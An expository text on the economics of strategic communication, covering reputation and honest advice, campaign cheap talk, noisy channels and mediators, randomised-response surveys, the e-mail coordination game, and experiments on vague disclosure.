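The possibility of honest mistakes helps enemies and hurts friends. An enemy whose lie comes to light can say that he had bad information, and the commander has to allow for that. If the enemy treats each round as his last, two true reports in a row will bring the commander's trust back from 0.12 to about 0.31. Benabou and Laroque conclude that opportunists can manipulate prices again and again "without ever being fully found out". They argue that the law may need to restrict insiders' trading where the public can't easily verify whether an insider was truthful, because the threat of a lost reputation isn't enough.

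A listener may also be unsure how competent her adviser is, and then a false statement can lower her opinion of his honesty, his ability or both. *The Confidence Game* (2026) treats both traits as unknown in a model of people deciding what to delegate to AI systems. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) replaces the listener's reasoning with a public credibility score that moves by a mechanical rule, and the sender must decide how to manage that score. The paper also cites a model in which a provider with noisy ratings either keeps a good reputation or never builds one.

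### Truths that sound disloyal

Sobel's model and Benabou and Laroque's model both assume that friends always tell the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, let friends choose what to say and found that they may lie too, even though they want exactly what the listener wants.

One of Morris's examples is a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War who thinks the United States should improve relations with Cuba but isn't soft on communism. Suppose better relations are equally likely to succeed or fail, and the analyst's evidence is right 75% of the time. The president thinks there is a 30% chance that the analyst is loyal, meaning that he shares her aims. Otherwise he is biased and wants better relations whatever the evidence. She will ask him about Cuba, learn whether he was right, and then ask him about another country.

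In the last round, the analyst has no reputation left to protect, so a loyal analyst reports his evidence and a biased one always recommends better relations. The more the president trusts the analyst, the more weight she gives to that recommendation. If her trust is 0.30, the recommendation raises her estimate of the probability that better relations will succeed from 0.50 to only 0.54. If she trusted him completely, her estimate would rise to 0.75. A loyal analyst wants her trust so that she will act on his good advice.

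Now go back to the first round, and suppose that loyal analysts are honest there as well. If biased analysts care equally about the two decisions, Morris's equations imply that they will always recommend better relations. The president's trust then changes as follows:

| Advice on Cuba | Outcome | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Improve relations | He was right | 0.24 |
| Improve relations | He was wrong | 0.10 |
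| Don't | Either | 1 |

An analyst who recommends better relations loses trust even when events prove him right. When better relations would succeed, 75% of loyal analysts and 100% of biased ones recommend them. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.75, and the odds that he is loyal fall from 3:7 to 2.25:7. They would fall further if events proved him wrong. Morris proves that in every equilibrium where advice conveys any information, the advice that biased advisers favour lowers trust and the opposite advice raises it, whatever the truth turns out to be.

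A loyal analyst whose evidence favours better relations must therefore choose between helping the president now and being believed later. With these numbers, he tells the truth if the second decision is less than about 8.5 times as important to him as the first. Above that threshold, full honesty can't be an equilibrium. If he sometimes says "don't" against his evidence, "don't" becomes less informative, so saying it falsely does less harm. Since fewer loyal analysts then recommend better relations, anyone who does looks more suspicious.

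If loyal advisers care enough about the future, the first round of advice conveys nothing. Loyal analysts can't set themselves apart by always saying "don't", because then neither answer would contain any information about Cuba, and the president would ignore both. A biased analyst would gain nothing by recommending better relations and would lose trust by doing so, so he would say "don't" as well.

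A compromise in which loyal analysts occasionally recommend better relations fails too. Because they care so little about today's decision, they would make that recommendation only if it barely reduced the president's trust in them. That requires biased analysts to make it hardly more often than loyal ones do. But if the recommendation barely reduced trust and still influenced the president, biased analysts would make it every time.

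The president might do better if she couldn't learn about the analyst from his first answer, for instance because a different president would ask the second question. Morris compares three effects of this change, any of which can be the largest, depending on the numbers. Loyal analysts would have no reason to hide their evidence, which would help her. But she would lose the chance to find out whether the analyst is loyal, and she would lose some restraint on biased analysts. In the example, a biased analyst who cares ten times as much about the second decision as the first will admit to evidence against better relations about 60% of the time, if loyal analysts are honest.

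Morris's result depends on the president knowing which way a disloyal analyst would lean. In Sobel's model, an enemy lies in whatever direction does harm, so a true statement always counts in the speaker's favour and a friend has no reason to avoid it. Morris's result also requires the adviser's evidence to be imperfect. If an adviser always knew the truth, the listener could treat any false statement as proof of bias, and advisers who cared enough about the future would be honest. His model assumes that the president can't pay the analyst for being right or commit in advance to how she will use his advice. Morris thinks the model fits public debate best, where speakers and listeners often have no other relationship.

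Advisers who want to look competent can also distort what they say. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) explains that a speaker may tell the truth to seem smart, but may also repeat what the audience already believes or make stronger claims than the evidence supports. An adviser with surprising evidence knows it is more likely than usual to be wrong, so he may keep it to himself. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) finds that this pull towards the listener's prior can disappear when advisers' rewards depend on an active choice by the listener rather than directly on her opinion of them.

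### Admitting to disagreement in an election

Some candidates for office openly disagree with the voters they are courting, even though every candidate seems to gain by claiming to share the voters' views, just as Sally wanted the demanding job whatever her ability. *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections* (Kartik and Van Weelden, 2017) offers a reason why disagreeing can help a candidate and why voters can believe a candidate who does it.

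In their model, the winner learns the relevant facts after the election and then chooses a policy. He cares about the policy, but he also wants voters to think he shares their views. If they are unsure about him, he panders by choosing whatever a like-minded politician would be more likely to choose, even when the facts favor another policy. If they already know he disagrees with them, he has no such reputation to protect. He then follows his own preferences, which are partly wrong from the voters' point of view, but he also responds more to the facts.

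When politicians care a lot about their reputations, pandering can do so much damage that voters prefer someone they know to disagree with them. Kartik and Van Weelden's example is Richard Nixon's opening to China. Everyone knew Nixon was an anti-communist, so he could go. A more moderate president might have stayed home for fear of looking soft on communism, the same fear that silenced the analyst on Cuba.

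Suppose 30% of candidates share the voters' views. If candidates' words meant nothing, voters would be unsure about every winner, which would lead to pandering. Suppose this pandering would be worse for voters than having a politician they knew disagreed with them. Suppose also that they would be equally happy with a politician they knew disagreed and one who is 60% likely to share their views. Then there can be an equilibrium in which all the like-minded candidates and two in seven of the others say "I share your values", while the remaining five in seven admit that they disagree.

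The claim raises trust from 0.30 to 0.60, and the admission lowers it to zero. These are the same numbers as for the commander's informant, but here trust changes without anyone checking what was said. Voters are willing to elect either kind of candidate, so a candidate can make the admission and still win. He gives up the chance of a good reputation in return for the freedom to do what he thinks best in office. Under the conditions Kartik and Van Weelden identify, this exchange can attract candidates who disagree with the voters but not those who agree with them.

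The admission also changes how the winner governs, although it isn't binding. Once voters know that he disagrees with them, he gains little by pretending otherwise. An informative campaign can therefore be better or worse for voters than an uninformative one. When voters are already very distrustful, a politician they are unsure about panders only a little. A candidate whose claim has just raised their trust will pander more, which can leave voters worse off than if they had ignored the campaign.

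The same argument wouldn't persuade Morris's president to prefer an analyst she knew to be biased. The analyst can only give advice, and advice from someone who always recommends the same thing is useless. But a politician makes decisions, which can still reflect the facts when he and the voters share some interests.

The evidence for this is thin. Kartik and Van Weelden point to John McCain, who called his campaign bus the "Straight Talk Express" in 2000, and to Michael Bloomberg, who won three terms as mayor of New York while taking positions that most of its voters opposed. But McCain lost the nomination that year, and voters may simply like candour.

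The paper also cites survey research by Rogowski and Tucker, who argue that voters are less likely to support a candidate when they are less certain of his ideology. Other work found no similar effect when voters were uncertain about which policies a candidate would enact. The model is consistent with both findings because its voters dislike uncertainty about a politician's motives but not about his actions. In the model, a politician whose views voters know is less predictable because he responds more to events.

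The model predicts that campaigns are more often informative when candidates care more about re-election, and testing this would be a sharper test. Kartik and Van Weelden suggest using politicians' salaries to measure how much they value office, and checking whether voters' beliefs about candidates change more during campaigns for better-paid posts.

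## An unreliable messenger and how noise can help

The advisers and candidates so far knew their messages would arrive as sent. If messages can go missing and the listener knows it, a speaker can sometimes convey more than he could if every message arrived. Roger Myerson gave an example with a carrier pigeon in 1991, and Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) write in *Noisy talk* that they know of no earlier discussion of the idea.

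A sender knows whether the state is A or B, which are equally likely. A receiver chooses x, y or z. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

The receiver does best with x if she is at least two-thirds sure of A, and with z if she is at least two-thirds sure of B. In between, she does best with y.

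If every message arrives, talk is useless here. If the receiver chose x after "A" and z after "B", the sender would say "A" in state B too, because he prefers x to z there. Telling the truth only some of the time doesn't help either. In state A he always sends whichever message makes x most likely, so any other message could come only from state B. She would answer it with z, his worst outcome, so he never sends it. She therefore learns nothing and chooses y, which gives her 2 and gives him 1 on average.

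Now suppose the sender's only means of communication is a pigeon that arrives half the time when released. He releases it in state A and keeps it at home in state B. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state is A and chooses x. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio of A to B is one half, because the pigeon fails to arrive half the time in state A and always in state B. The probability of A falls to 1/3, which makes y and z both give her 2 on average, so she is willing to choose y.

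The sender has no reason to depart from this plan. In state A, releasing the pigeon gets him 1 on average and keeping it gets him 0. In state B, keeping it gets him 2 and releasing it gets him 1.5. His average payoff rises from 1 to 1.5, and hers rises from 2 to 2.25.

In state B the sender is willing to stay silent because the receiver can't be sure why no pigeon came. If the pigeon arrived more than half the time, its absence would be such strong evidence of B that the receiver would choose z, and the sender would then want to release the pigeon in state B too.

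### Memos that go missing

The same method works for the minister and her biased official. With a bias of 0.25, talk over a reliable channel conveys nothing, and the minister's expected loss is 0.0833.

Suppose instead that the official can send a memo, but one memo in ten goes missing. He sends one only if the right budget is above 1/6. If the memo arrives, she sets the budget at 0.583, the midpoint of the remaining range. A quarter of the time, nothing arrives. In two thirds of those cases he sent nothing, and the right budget averages 0.083. In the other third the memo went missing, and the right budget averages 0.583. Her best budget when nothing arrives is therefore 0.25. If the right budget is exactly 1/6, the official wants 0.417, halfway between 0.25 and 0.583, so he is indifferent between sending the memo and not sending it. Her expected loss falls to 0.0625.

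If no memos went missing, an official who stayed silent would get a budget of only 0.083, and many officials with poor projects would send a memo to avoid that. The minister's doubt raises the budget she sets after silence, and every official wants her to set a higher budget.

Blume and colleagues mostly study garbled messages instead of missing ones. With probability ε, the minister receives a message drawn at random from all the possible ones, and she can't tell that this has happened. Otherwise she receives what the official sent. The chance that she receives message m when the state is s is therefore

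(1 − ε) × chance that he sends m in state s + ε × chance that an error produces m

Bayes' rule then gives her posterior for each state. The official can ignore errors when he chooses his message, because his choice doesn't affect how likely they are.

In the equilibrium that Blume and colleagues use for their main results, officials with the lowest states pick at random from almost all the available messages. Each of the other groups has a single message reserved for it. There are so many possible messages that a random error practically never produces a reserved one, so the minister knows that a reserved message is genuine. Any other message may be an error or come from an official with a very low state, and she treats it like a missing memo.

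With a bias of 0.1 and an error in one message out of 126, the equilibrium is:

| Right budget | What the official sends | Budget the minister sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.04 | Any unreserved message | 0.10 |
| 0.04 to 0.32 | First reserved message | 0.18 |
| 0.32 to 1 | Second reserved message | 0.66 |

Over a reliable channel, an official with this bias can distinguish only two intervals. The third interval, which the unreliable channel makes possible, reduces the minister's expected loss by 0.0028. The errors themselves add about 0.0004 to her loss. Another 0.0015 is added because she can't tell errors from genuine low messages. Errors are rare, but they make up one in six of the unreserved messages she receives. Overall, her expected loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

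Blume and colleagues prove that a small enough amount of noise helps for almost every bias below 1/2. The exceptions are 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on, where no noisy scheme can improve on the best advice over a reliable channel. For biases from 1/4 up to 1/2, any amount of noise helps, because talk over a reliable channel conveys nothing.

The channel's error rate doesn't have to be exactly right. If some messages fail more often than others, officials with higher states can use ones that fail at about the right rate, and officials with the lowest states can use the rest. But the players must share the right code. The intervals change with the number of messages each group uses, so the same error rate allows a range of equilibria, including babbling.

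When the official is unbiased, noise only does harm. He and the minister can limit the damage by agreeing on a small set of code words that errors are unlikely to produce, so she can recognise a genuine message.

### The most a mediator can do

Instead of relying on a faulty channel, the minister and the official could use a mediator, a neutral third party who hears the official in private and then recommends a budget. The minister is free to ignore the recommendation. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, worked out how much any mediator can achieve. Their equations imply that in every equilibrium, with or without a mediator,

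minister's expected loss = ⅓ × [b(1 − b) + expected loss of an official whose state is 0]

The official must have no reason to misreport, which fixes how his expected loss changes from one state to the next. The minister must be willing to follow each recommendation, so each budget must equal the average of the states that lead to it. When both conditions hold, the official's expected loss in the lowest state determines everything else.

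The lowest official wants a budget of b. In the best case he gets exactly that, and the minister loses b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.0625 with a bias of 0.25. The memo scheme already achieves this loss, because silence gets the lowest official the 0.25 he wants. Under babbling he gets 0.5, and the formula gives the familiar 0.0833.

| Bias | Best error rate | Loss with reliable talk | Loss with the best noise or mediator | Loss if the official decides up to a ceiling |
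|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.8% | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 6.3% | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 13.5% | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 |
| 0.40 | 19.6% | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.0747 |

Noise makes almost no difference when the bias is small. It helps most at a bias of 0.25, where it removes a quarter of the minister's loss.

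The last column shows what she could achieve by binding herself to accept whatever budget the official chose, up to a ceiling of 1 − b. She does better this way than with any mediator for every bias below 1/2. But she has to keep her word even when his choice shows her that the right budget is lower, whereas with a mediator she never has to act against her own judgement.

The mediator must sometimes choose at random, because one who only passed on the official's reports or withheld some of them would do nothing the official couldn't do himself. When the official's bias is 0.25, the best mediator recommends 0.25 one time in ten, whatever the official reports. The rest of the time, he recommends 0.25 if the state is below 1/6 and 0.583 if it is above.

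### Leaving part of a conversation to chance

Two people can also create this kind of uncertainty by themselves, as Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, showed. Their method, applied to an official with a bias of 0.1, works like this:

1. The official says whether the right budget is below or above 0.2. At the same moment, he and the minister each name a number from 1 to 9. They add the two numbers and subtract 9 if the total is more than 9.
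2. If he said "below", she sets a budget of 0.1.
3. If he said "above" and the result is between 1 and 4, they stop talking and she sets 0.6.
4. If he said "above" and the result is between 5 and 9, he tells her whether the right budget is above 0.4. She sets 0.7 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't.

As long as one of them picks a number at random, the other can't influence the result. An official whose state is exactly 0.2 wants 0.3. If he says "below", he gets 0.1 and loses 0.04. If he says "above", he gets 0.3 five times in nine and loses nothing, but four times in nine he gets 0.6 and loses 0.09, so his average loss is also 0.04. Officials with lower states would lose more by saying "above" than by saying "below", so they admit that they are below 0.2. The minister's expected loss is 0.0300, the same as with the best mediator.

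The scheme depends on the official disliking risk, whereas noise helps even if his loss grows in proportion to his distance from his ideal. The scheme also requires both players to end the conversation when the numbers require it, even though both would gain on average by continuing, just as Kivinen and Kuzmics's players would both gain by forgetting a lie. If officials expected the conversation to continue, those just below 0.2 would say "above".

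Goltsman and colleagues prove that direct conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match the best mediator only if the bias is at most 1/8 (or at least 1/2, where a mediator doesn't help either). Krishna and Morgan describe a second scheme that helps up to a bias of about 0.35, but nobody has shown whether it is the best available. For larger biases, Goltsman and colleagues knew of no informative conversation without a mediator.

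The benefits of mediation are harder to find in the laboratory. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019) reports an experiment in which, in equilibrium, direct talk should have conveyed nothing useful, while talk through a mediator could have helped both players. Senders who talked directly revealed more than predicted at first, then drifted towards sending the same messages whatever they knew. With a mediator, senders moved towards a different message for each state, but they consistently revealed less than the theory predicts. The mediator raised payoffs moderately. In the published version (2023), Blume, Lai and Lim also sharpen the prediction with a level-k model that starts from the ordinary meaning of the messages.

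Mediators may also help rivals like the leaders who feared each other. In Hörner, Morelli and Squintani's model, each side privately tells a mediator how strong it is. The mediator then recommends a settlement that leaves each side unsure of the other's strength, which can prevent more conflicts than direct talk. But when experimenters used a computer that followed the best mediation plan, participants were more honest with it than with each other and still fought just as often. The most peaceful equilibrium requires nearly everyone to be completely truthful, and small departures from honesty were enough to undo it.

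### Surveys that protect people who tell the truth

Survey researchers deliberately add noise when they ask about things people would rather hide. In a technique called randomised response, a device such as a spinner determines what each person has to answer, and only that person sees the result.

Suppose half the employees of a firm have stolen from it. Each employee spins a spinner that lands on "I have stolen" 30% of the time and "I have never stolen" 70% of the time, then answers "true" or "false". The researcher hears the answer but doesn't see the statement. If everyone is honest, thieves say "true" 30% of the time and others say it 70% of the time. Hearing "false" raises the probability that someone is a thief from 50% to 70%, and hearing "true" lowers it to 30%, so no answer proves whether someone has stolen. In a large group, though, the researcher can estimate the share of thieves.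 If 58% of the answers in another firm were "true", the share t would satisfy 0.3t + 0.7(1 − t) = 0.58, so t would be 30%.

Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Eliciting private information with noise*, treat this as a game in which people dislike both lying and looking guilty. One can measure people's honesty by how much extra suspicion they would accept to avoid lying. Someone with an honesty of 0.4 would let the researcher's probability that he is a thief rise by up to 40 percentage points.

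If the researcher asks directly and everyone denies stealing, a denial leaves the probability of guilt at 50% and a confession raises it to 100%. Lying therefore reduces suspicion by 50 points, and thieves confess only if their honesty is above 0.5. With the spinner, lying reduces suspicion by at most 40 points, from 70% to 30%, so an honesty of 0.4 is enough for everyone to tell the truth. Less honest people need a spinner closer to 50–50, which protects them better but makes their answers less informative.

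The supplement to the paper measures what the researcher learns in bits, where one bit would be enough to settle whether someone is a thief. Its formulas give:

| Honesty | Bits learned by asking directly | Bits learned from truthful answers with the best spinner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Truthful answers to the spinner are more informative than answers to a direct question only if honesty is below about 0.743. Above that, enough thieves confess when asked directly that adding noise makes the answers less informative.

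These figures describe the best equilibrium, but there are many others. For instance, people with an honesty of 0.4 might all say "true" whatever the spinner shows, because they expect the researcher to take "false" as a confession. A researcher who assumed they were truthful would then get a badly wrong estimate.

In the experiment, randomised response made people tell the truth more often, even when the truth made them look worse. But a 2013 version of the paper reports that the experimenters learned less overall, because the increase in honesty was too small to make up for the noise.

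Outside this game, the results are mixed. Direct questioning underestimated how many people in Mississippi had voted against an anti-abortion referendum in 2011, and randomised response came much closer to the official count. But *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found that randomised response produced lower estimates of sensitive behaviour than direct questions in most of nine experiments. People worried that others would interpret an innocent answer as an admission, much like the employees who all say "true".

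*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* deals with a harder problem, in which employees fear retaliation for what they report. In its theoretical analysis, the popular versions of randomised response are no better than direct questions, because respondents can undo the noise by lying. This fits Blume, Lai and Lim's model, in which people who don't mind lying at all are truthful only with a 50–50 spinner, which makes their answers uninformative. The alternative is to change some answers after people have given them, for example by recording one "no" in five as a "yes". Employees can't undo this, and anyone who says "yes" can blame the system. This method improved information both in theory and in the laboratory, although the laboratory results didn't match the theory in every respect.

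### When the receiver misjudges the noise

Myerson's example works only if the sender can't make up for lost pigeons. If he could, he would release ten in state A so that at least one almost certainly arrived. The receiver would then take the absence of pigeons as proof of state B and choose z, so the sender would release pigeons in state B too. The sender also can't create the noise himself by being vague, because he would be vague only when it suited him. For cases where nobody trusts the person who runs the channel, Lyandres (2025) proposes using a blockchain to produce randomness that everyone can verify.

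The receiver also needs to know roughly how often messages fail. Suppose the pigeon arrives half the time, but she thinks it arrives 90% of the time and expects the sender to follow the original plan. When no pigeon comes, she puts the probability of A at 1/11 and chooses z. A sender who knows this releases the pigeon in both states. The receiver then averages 1.5, less than the 2 she would get by ignoring pigeons.

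The opposite mistake helps them both. If the pigeon arrives 90% of the time but the receiver thinks it arrives half the time, she still chooses y when none comes, and the sender still keeps it at home in state B. She averages 2.45 and he averages 1.9. Both do better than if the pigeon really arrived only half the time, because they still benefit from her doubt but fewer pigeons go missing.

### Noise in what the adviser knows

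Errors that happen before the adviser speaks can have the opposite effect. Suppose the official has a bias of 0.2, and his reading of the right budget is correct 75% of the time and a random number between 0 and 1 otherwise. He can't tell whether a given reading is correct, so his best estimate is three quarters of the reading plus 0.125, which always falls between 0.125 and 0.875. He still wants 0.2 more than his estimate. Relative to this narrower range, his bias is 0.2/0.75, or about 0.27, which is too large for any communication. If he had known the right budget exactly, he could have told the minister whether it was low or high.

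It matters whether the adviser knows he is uninformed. In a model by Austen-Smith, which Blume and colleagues describe, an adviser may know nothing about the state and can speak only if he is informed. Informed advisers who observe low states can then stay silent and pass for uninformed ones, just as the official's silence could pass for a missing memo. Some communication is possible at biases where a fully informed adviser could convey nothing.

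Coarse but accurate knowledge can help even more. If an official with a bias of 0.1 can find out only which quarter of the range contains the right budget, his best estimates are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. These are far enough apart that he reports honestly, just as he would if the right budget could take only a few values. The minister's expected loss is 0.0052, compared with 0.0308 when the official knows the exact budget. Moreno de Barreda points to work by Fischer and Stocken and by Ivanov on how the precision of an expert's information affects communication.

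### Confirmations that never end

Even a tiny chance of losing a message can do great harm when two people need to act together. Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with a game about e-mail, retold here with Artemis and Calliope. There is a stag in the valley on half of all days, and only Artemis can see whether it's there. If they both hunt it, each gains 1. A hunter who goes alone, or who goes when there is no stag, loses 2. A hunter who stays home gains and loses nothing.

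When there is a stag, Artemis's computer automatically e-mails Calliope's, which automatically sends a confirmation. Artemis's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing, which happens to one message in a hundred. Each hunter can see how many messages her own computer has sent.

Artemis stays at home when there is no stag. If Calliope receives nothing, she is 99% sure that there is no stag, so she stays at home too. Suppose Artemis has seen a stag and her computer has sent one e-mail but received no confirmation. Either the e-mail or the confirmation was lost. The e-mail is slightly more likely to have been lost, because a confirmation can be lost only if the e-mail arrived. Artemis therefore thinks it more likely than not that Calliope heard nothing and is staying at home, so she stays at home as well. Calliope faces the same problem if she received the first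 e-mail but got no answer to her confirmation, and the same reasoning applies to every later message. They never hunt, even after fifty confirmations each, although both have known about the stag since the first e-mail arrived.

The countries in Acharya and Ramsay's model face a similar chain of doubt about whether weapons favour attackers. As in the arms race, real players might not reason through the whole chain.

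The confirmations cause the problem more than the risk of losing a message does. If Artemis's computer sent one e-mail and Calliope's never replied, Calliope could hunt whenever she received it. Artemis would be 99% sure of company and would expect to gain 0.97 by going. They could also hunt together under any fixed limit on the number of confirmations, because whoever sends the last message can be 99% sure it arrived.

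## A vague answer and what it does to trust

Artemis's e-mails went missing by accident, so a lost message gave her no reason to think less of Calliope. But a vague answer is often deliberate. Suppose a client asks her building contractor whether the project is on budget, and he replies that costs are "evolving". She can draw conclusions about both the budget and him.

As with the garbled messages at the start, her trust in him should fall only if untrustworthy contractors give vague answers more often than trustworthy ones do.

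### When vagueness counts against the speaker

Suppose the client thinks there is a 30% chance that her contractor is trustworthy, and that half of all projects are over budget, whoever runs them. Contractors know how the budget stands 90% of the time. Trustworthy ones give a clear answer whenever they know. Untrustworthy ones give a clear answer if the news is good, but if it is bad they give a vague answer rather than lie, because the client could later catch them. Contractors who don't know are always vague.

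Trustworthy contractors are then vague 10% of the time and untrustworthy ones 55% of the time. A vague answer lowers the client's trust to 0.07 and raises the chance that the project is over budget to 88%. Both effects shrink if contractors are often unsure themselves:

| How often contractors know | Trustworthy ones are vague | Untrustworthy ones are vague | Trust after a vague answer | Chance the project is over budget |
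|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 55% | 0.07 | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 0.22 | 63% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 0.28 | 54% |

The example also assumes that a contractor with good news would share it. If his firm forbids all its contractors to discuss budgets, and they all obey, the client learns nothing about the budget or the contractor from a vague answer.

Vagueness can even be a sign of trustworthiness. Untrustworthy contractors in the example avoid outright lies because the client can check. If she couldn't, they might always say "on budget". Only a trustworthy contractor who didn't know the answer would then be vague, so a vague answer would raise her trust to 1, and a clear "on budget" would lower it to 0.16. Vagueness can also be a good sign if a contractor has promised a third party to keep the figures private. If he is unwilling to break his promise or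 lie, he has to be vague, while a less scrupulous contractor can make up a number.

People also have innocent social reasons to be vague. Silver (2022) notes that people regard declining to answer as polite and considerate when the answer might cause discomfort or conflict.

A vague speaker may also be hiding something from a third person who is listening. *What happens in vagueness* (2025) reports experiments in which a schemer and an accomplice could work together to take money from another player. Schemers were more likely to send a vague message, such as "Some things are better left unsaid", when a player in the role of a cop was watching. The accomplice usually went along with the scheme, so the vagueness doesn't seem to have deterred him.

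### Assuming the worst

Economists have a stronger argument for reading vague answers sceptically when senders can withhold the truth but can't lie. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) use a simple game of this kind in *Spin Doctors*. A sender sees a whole number from 0 to 5, each equally likely. He wants the receiver to guess as high as possible, while she wants to guess correctly. He can stay silent or name any range that contains the number.

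Senders reveal their numbers starting with the highest, like the workers with evidence that nobody could fake. A sender with a 5 does best to prove it, so the receiver can rule out a 5 when she hears "2 to 5". A sender with a 4 then does best to prove that he has at least a 4, and one with a 3 that he has at least a 3. That leaves only a sender with a 2, so the receiver can take "2 to 5" to mean 2.

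Grossman and Milgrom developed the unravelling argument around 1981. Hagenbach and Saucet's *Motivated Skepticism* (2022) states the general result that in every equilibrium the receiver learns the truth, and she reads each vague message as the worst case consistent with it. For example, if a student says only that he was "in the top ten", she concludes that he came tenth.

Being sceptical about the number is different from distrusting the sender. The receiver already knows that every sender wants a high guess. If all senders with a 2 say "2 to 5", she can infer the number exactly but learns nothing new about the sender's character. Her trust can fall only if some senders would have volunteered the bad news, as the trustworthy contractors did.

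The argument also holds only if the receiver knows that the sender is informed. Suppose that one sender in five doesn't know the number, has to stay silent and can't prove his ignorance. Senders with a 0 or a 1 can now pass for uninformed by staying silent. A rational receiver who hears nothing should guess about 1.4, so a sender with a 1 does better by staying silent than by admitting it. Hagenbach and Saucet cite two experiments, by King and Wallin and by Dickhaut and co-authors, in which unravelling failed more often when senders were less likely to be informed.

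Disclosure is often incomplete outside the laboratory too. Deversi and colleagues cite studies showing that makers of salad dressing don't volunteer the fat content when it is high, and that film studios avoid showing weak films to critics before release. If customers always assumed the worst, these companies would gain little by keeping quiet.

### Receivers who take the midpoint

In the model that Deversi and colleagues tested, some receivers naively treat all the numbers in a range as equally likely, so after "2 to 5" they guess 3.5. A sender can exploit this by naming a range from his true number up to 5, because a sceptical receiver will then guess the true number and a naive one will guess higher.

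In the experiment, 158 participants in Munich played 15 rounds with changing partners and learned the true number after each round. In one treatment, senders could name any range containing their number. For every number except 1, the most common message was the one the model predicted. Senders whose number was 1 most often stayed silent.

Many receivers were misled. After silence or a vague range, the true number averaged 13% of the way from the bottom of the range to the top, but receivers' guesses averaged 25%. The guesses clustered at the bottom of the range, where a sceptic would guess, and at the midpoint. Deversi and colleagues classified 57% of receivers as sophisticated because they hardly ever chose the midpoint.

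In the other treatment, senders could only give the exact number or stay silent. They disclosed something in 52% of rounds, compared with 75% when they could use ranges. Silence also misled people. When senders stayed silent, the number was on average a quarter of the way up the scale, but the average guess was a third of the way up.

Requiring precision significantly reduced the average errors of naive receivers. Across all receivers, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. It became significant when Deversi and colleagues looked only at senders who behaved as the model predicts, but they chose that restriction after seeing the results. A few senders who failed to disclose a 5 had caused very large errors, mostly in the treatment that required precision. Receivers also became more sceptical with experience. This may be harder outside the laboratory, where people often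 don't find out what a sender was hiding with a vague answer.

Some organizations limit this kind of vagueness. Stiftung Warentest, a German product tester, gives each product an exact mark and a summary such as "very good". It doesn't let companies advertise the summary without the mark.

A sender who must disclose everything can still make the answer hard to work out. Jin, Luca and Martin studied a game in which senders had to reveal their number but could present it as the sum of a string of numbers. Deversi and colleagues report that senders with low numbers did this, and that it fooled some receivers because they were overconfident in their ability to interpret the strings.

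A receiver who can't finish the sum can still use the unravelling argument. A sender with a high number would have written it plainly, so a long string suggests a low one. But an overconfident receiver trusts her own answer and doesn't think she needs this clue. Experience with vague ranges might therefore not help her much with complex strings, since she is making a different mistake.

### When the worst case is about the listener

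People may also avoid a sceptical conclusion because they don't like it. Hagenbach and Saucet tested this online with 464 participants, mostly students in Berlin. Everyone first took a 15-question intelligence test. In each of ten later rounds, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and told the receiver a range that contained it. For some receivers, the number was their rank on the test among five people, with 1 the best, while for others it was a rank with no particular meaning. Senders knew it only as a secret number, so they had no reason to treat the two groups differently.

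Hagenbach and Saucet also varied the senders' incentives. Some earned more if the receiver guessed a high number, which meant a bad rank, and others if she guessed a low one. When a sender who wants a low guess says "1 to 3", a sceptical receiver should conclude that the number is 3. If the number is her rank on the test, she has to accept that she came third, even though she could believe she came first without contradicting the message.

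Their measure of scepticism is 1 if the receiver guesses the end of the range that the sender would like least, and 0 if she guesses the other end. The estimated averages after vague messages were:

| | Rank has no meaning | Rank on the intelligence test |
|---|---|---|
| Sender wants her to guess a bad rank | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Sender wants her to guess a good rank | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Receivers were significantly less sceptical when the sceptical conclusion was unflattering than when the rank meant nothing, and the effect was larger when the message implied an especially bad rank. They were not significantly more sceptical when the conclusion was flattering. Receivers in the unflattering case knew how to make the sceptical inference, since those in the flattering case made it about the same test. Avoiding it cost them about €1.35 a round compared with always guessing sceptically, in a game where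 each round was worth between €1 and €5.

A vague seller may therefore do best with customers who want to believe him. Hagenbach and Saucet give the example of people who would like a product to be environmentally friendly. Such a customer may interpret "made with recycled materials" more favorably than she would an equally vague statement about something she didn't care about.

### When vagueness replaces a lie

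In all these experiments, the rules stopped senders from lying. When people can lie, some of them use vagueness to avoid it.

Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, studied a leader and a follower who each decide whether to contribute to a joint project. Only the leader knows whether the project's value is low, medium or high. She decides first, and the follower sees her decision. When the value is medium, each earns 90 points if both contribute and 40 if neither does, but a follower who keeps his money while the leader contributes earns 100. The leader would like to hide a medium value, because a follower who thinks medium and high are equally likely does best by contributing.

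The participants were 96 people in Tilburg, who played 21 rounds each. In one treatment, leaders could send no messages. In another they had to name one value, which could be false, and in a third they could also name several values or leave the message blank. When the value was medium, leaders sent these messages:

| Message | Only exact messages allowed | Vague messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The true value | 28% | 28% |
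| A false value | 72% | 32% |
| Vague or blank | – | 40% |

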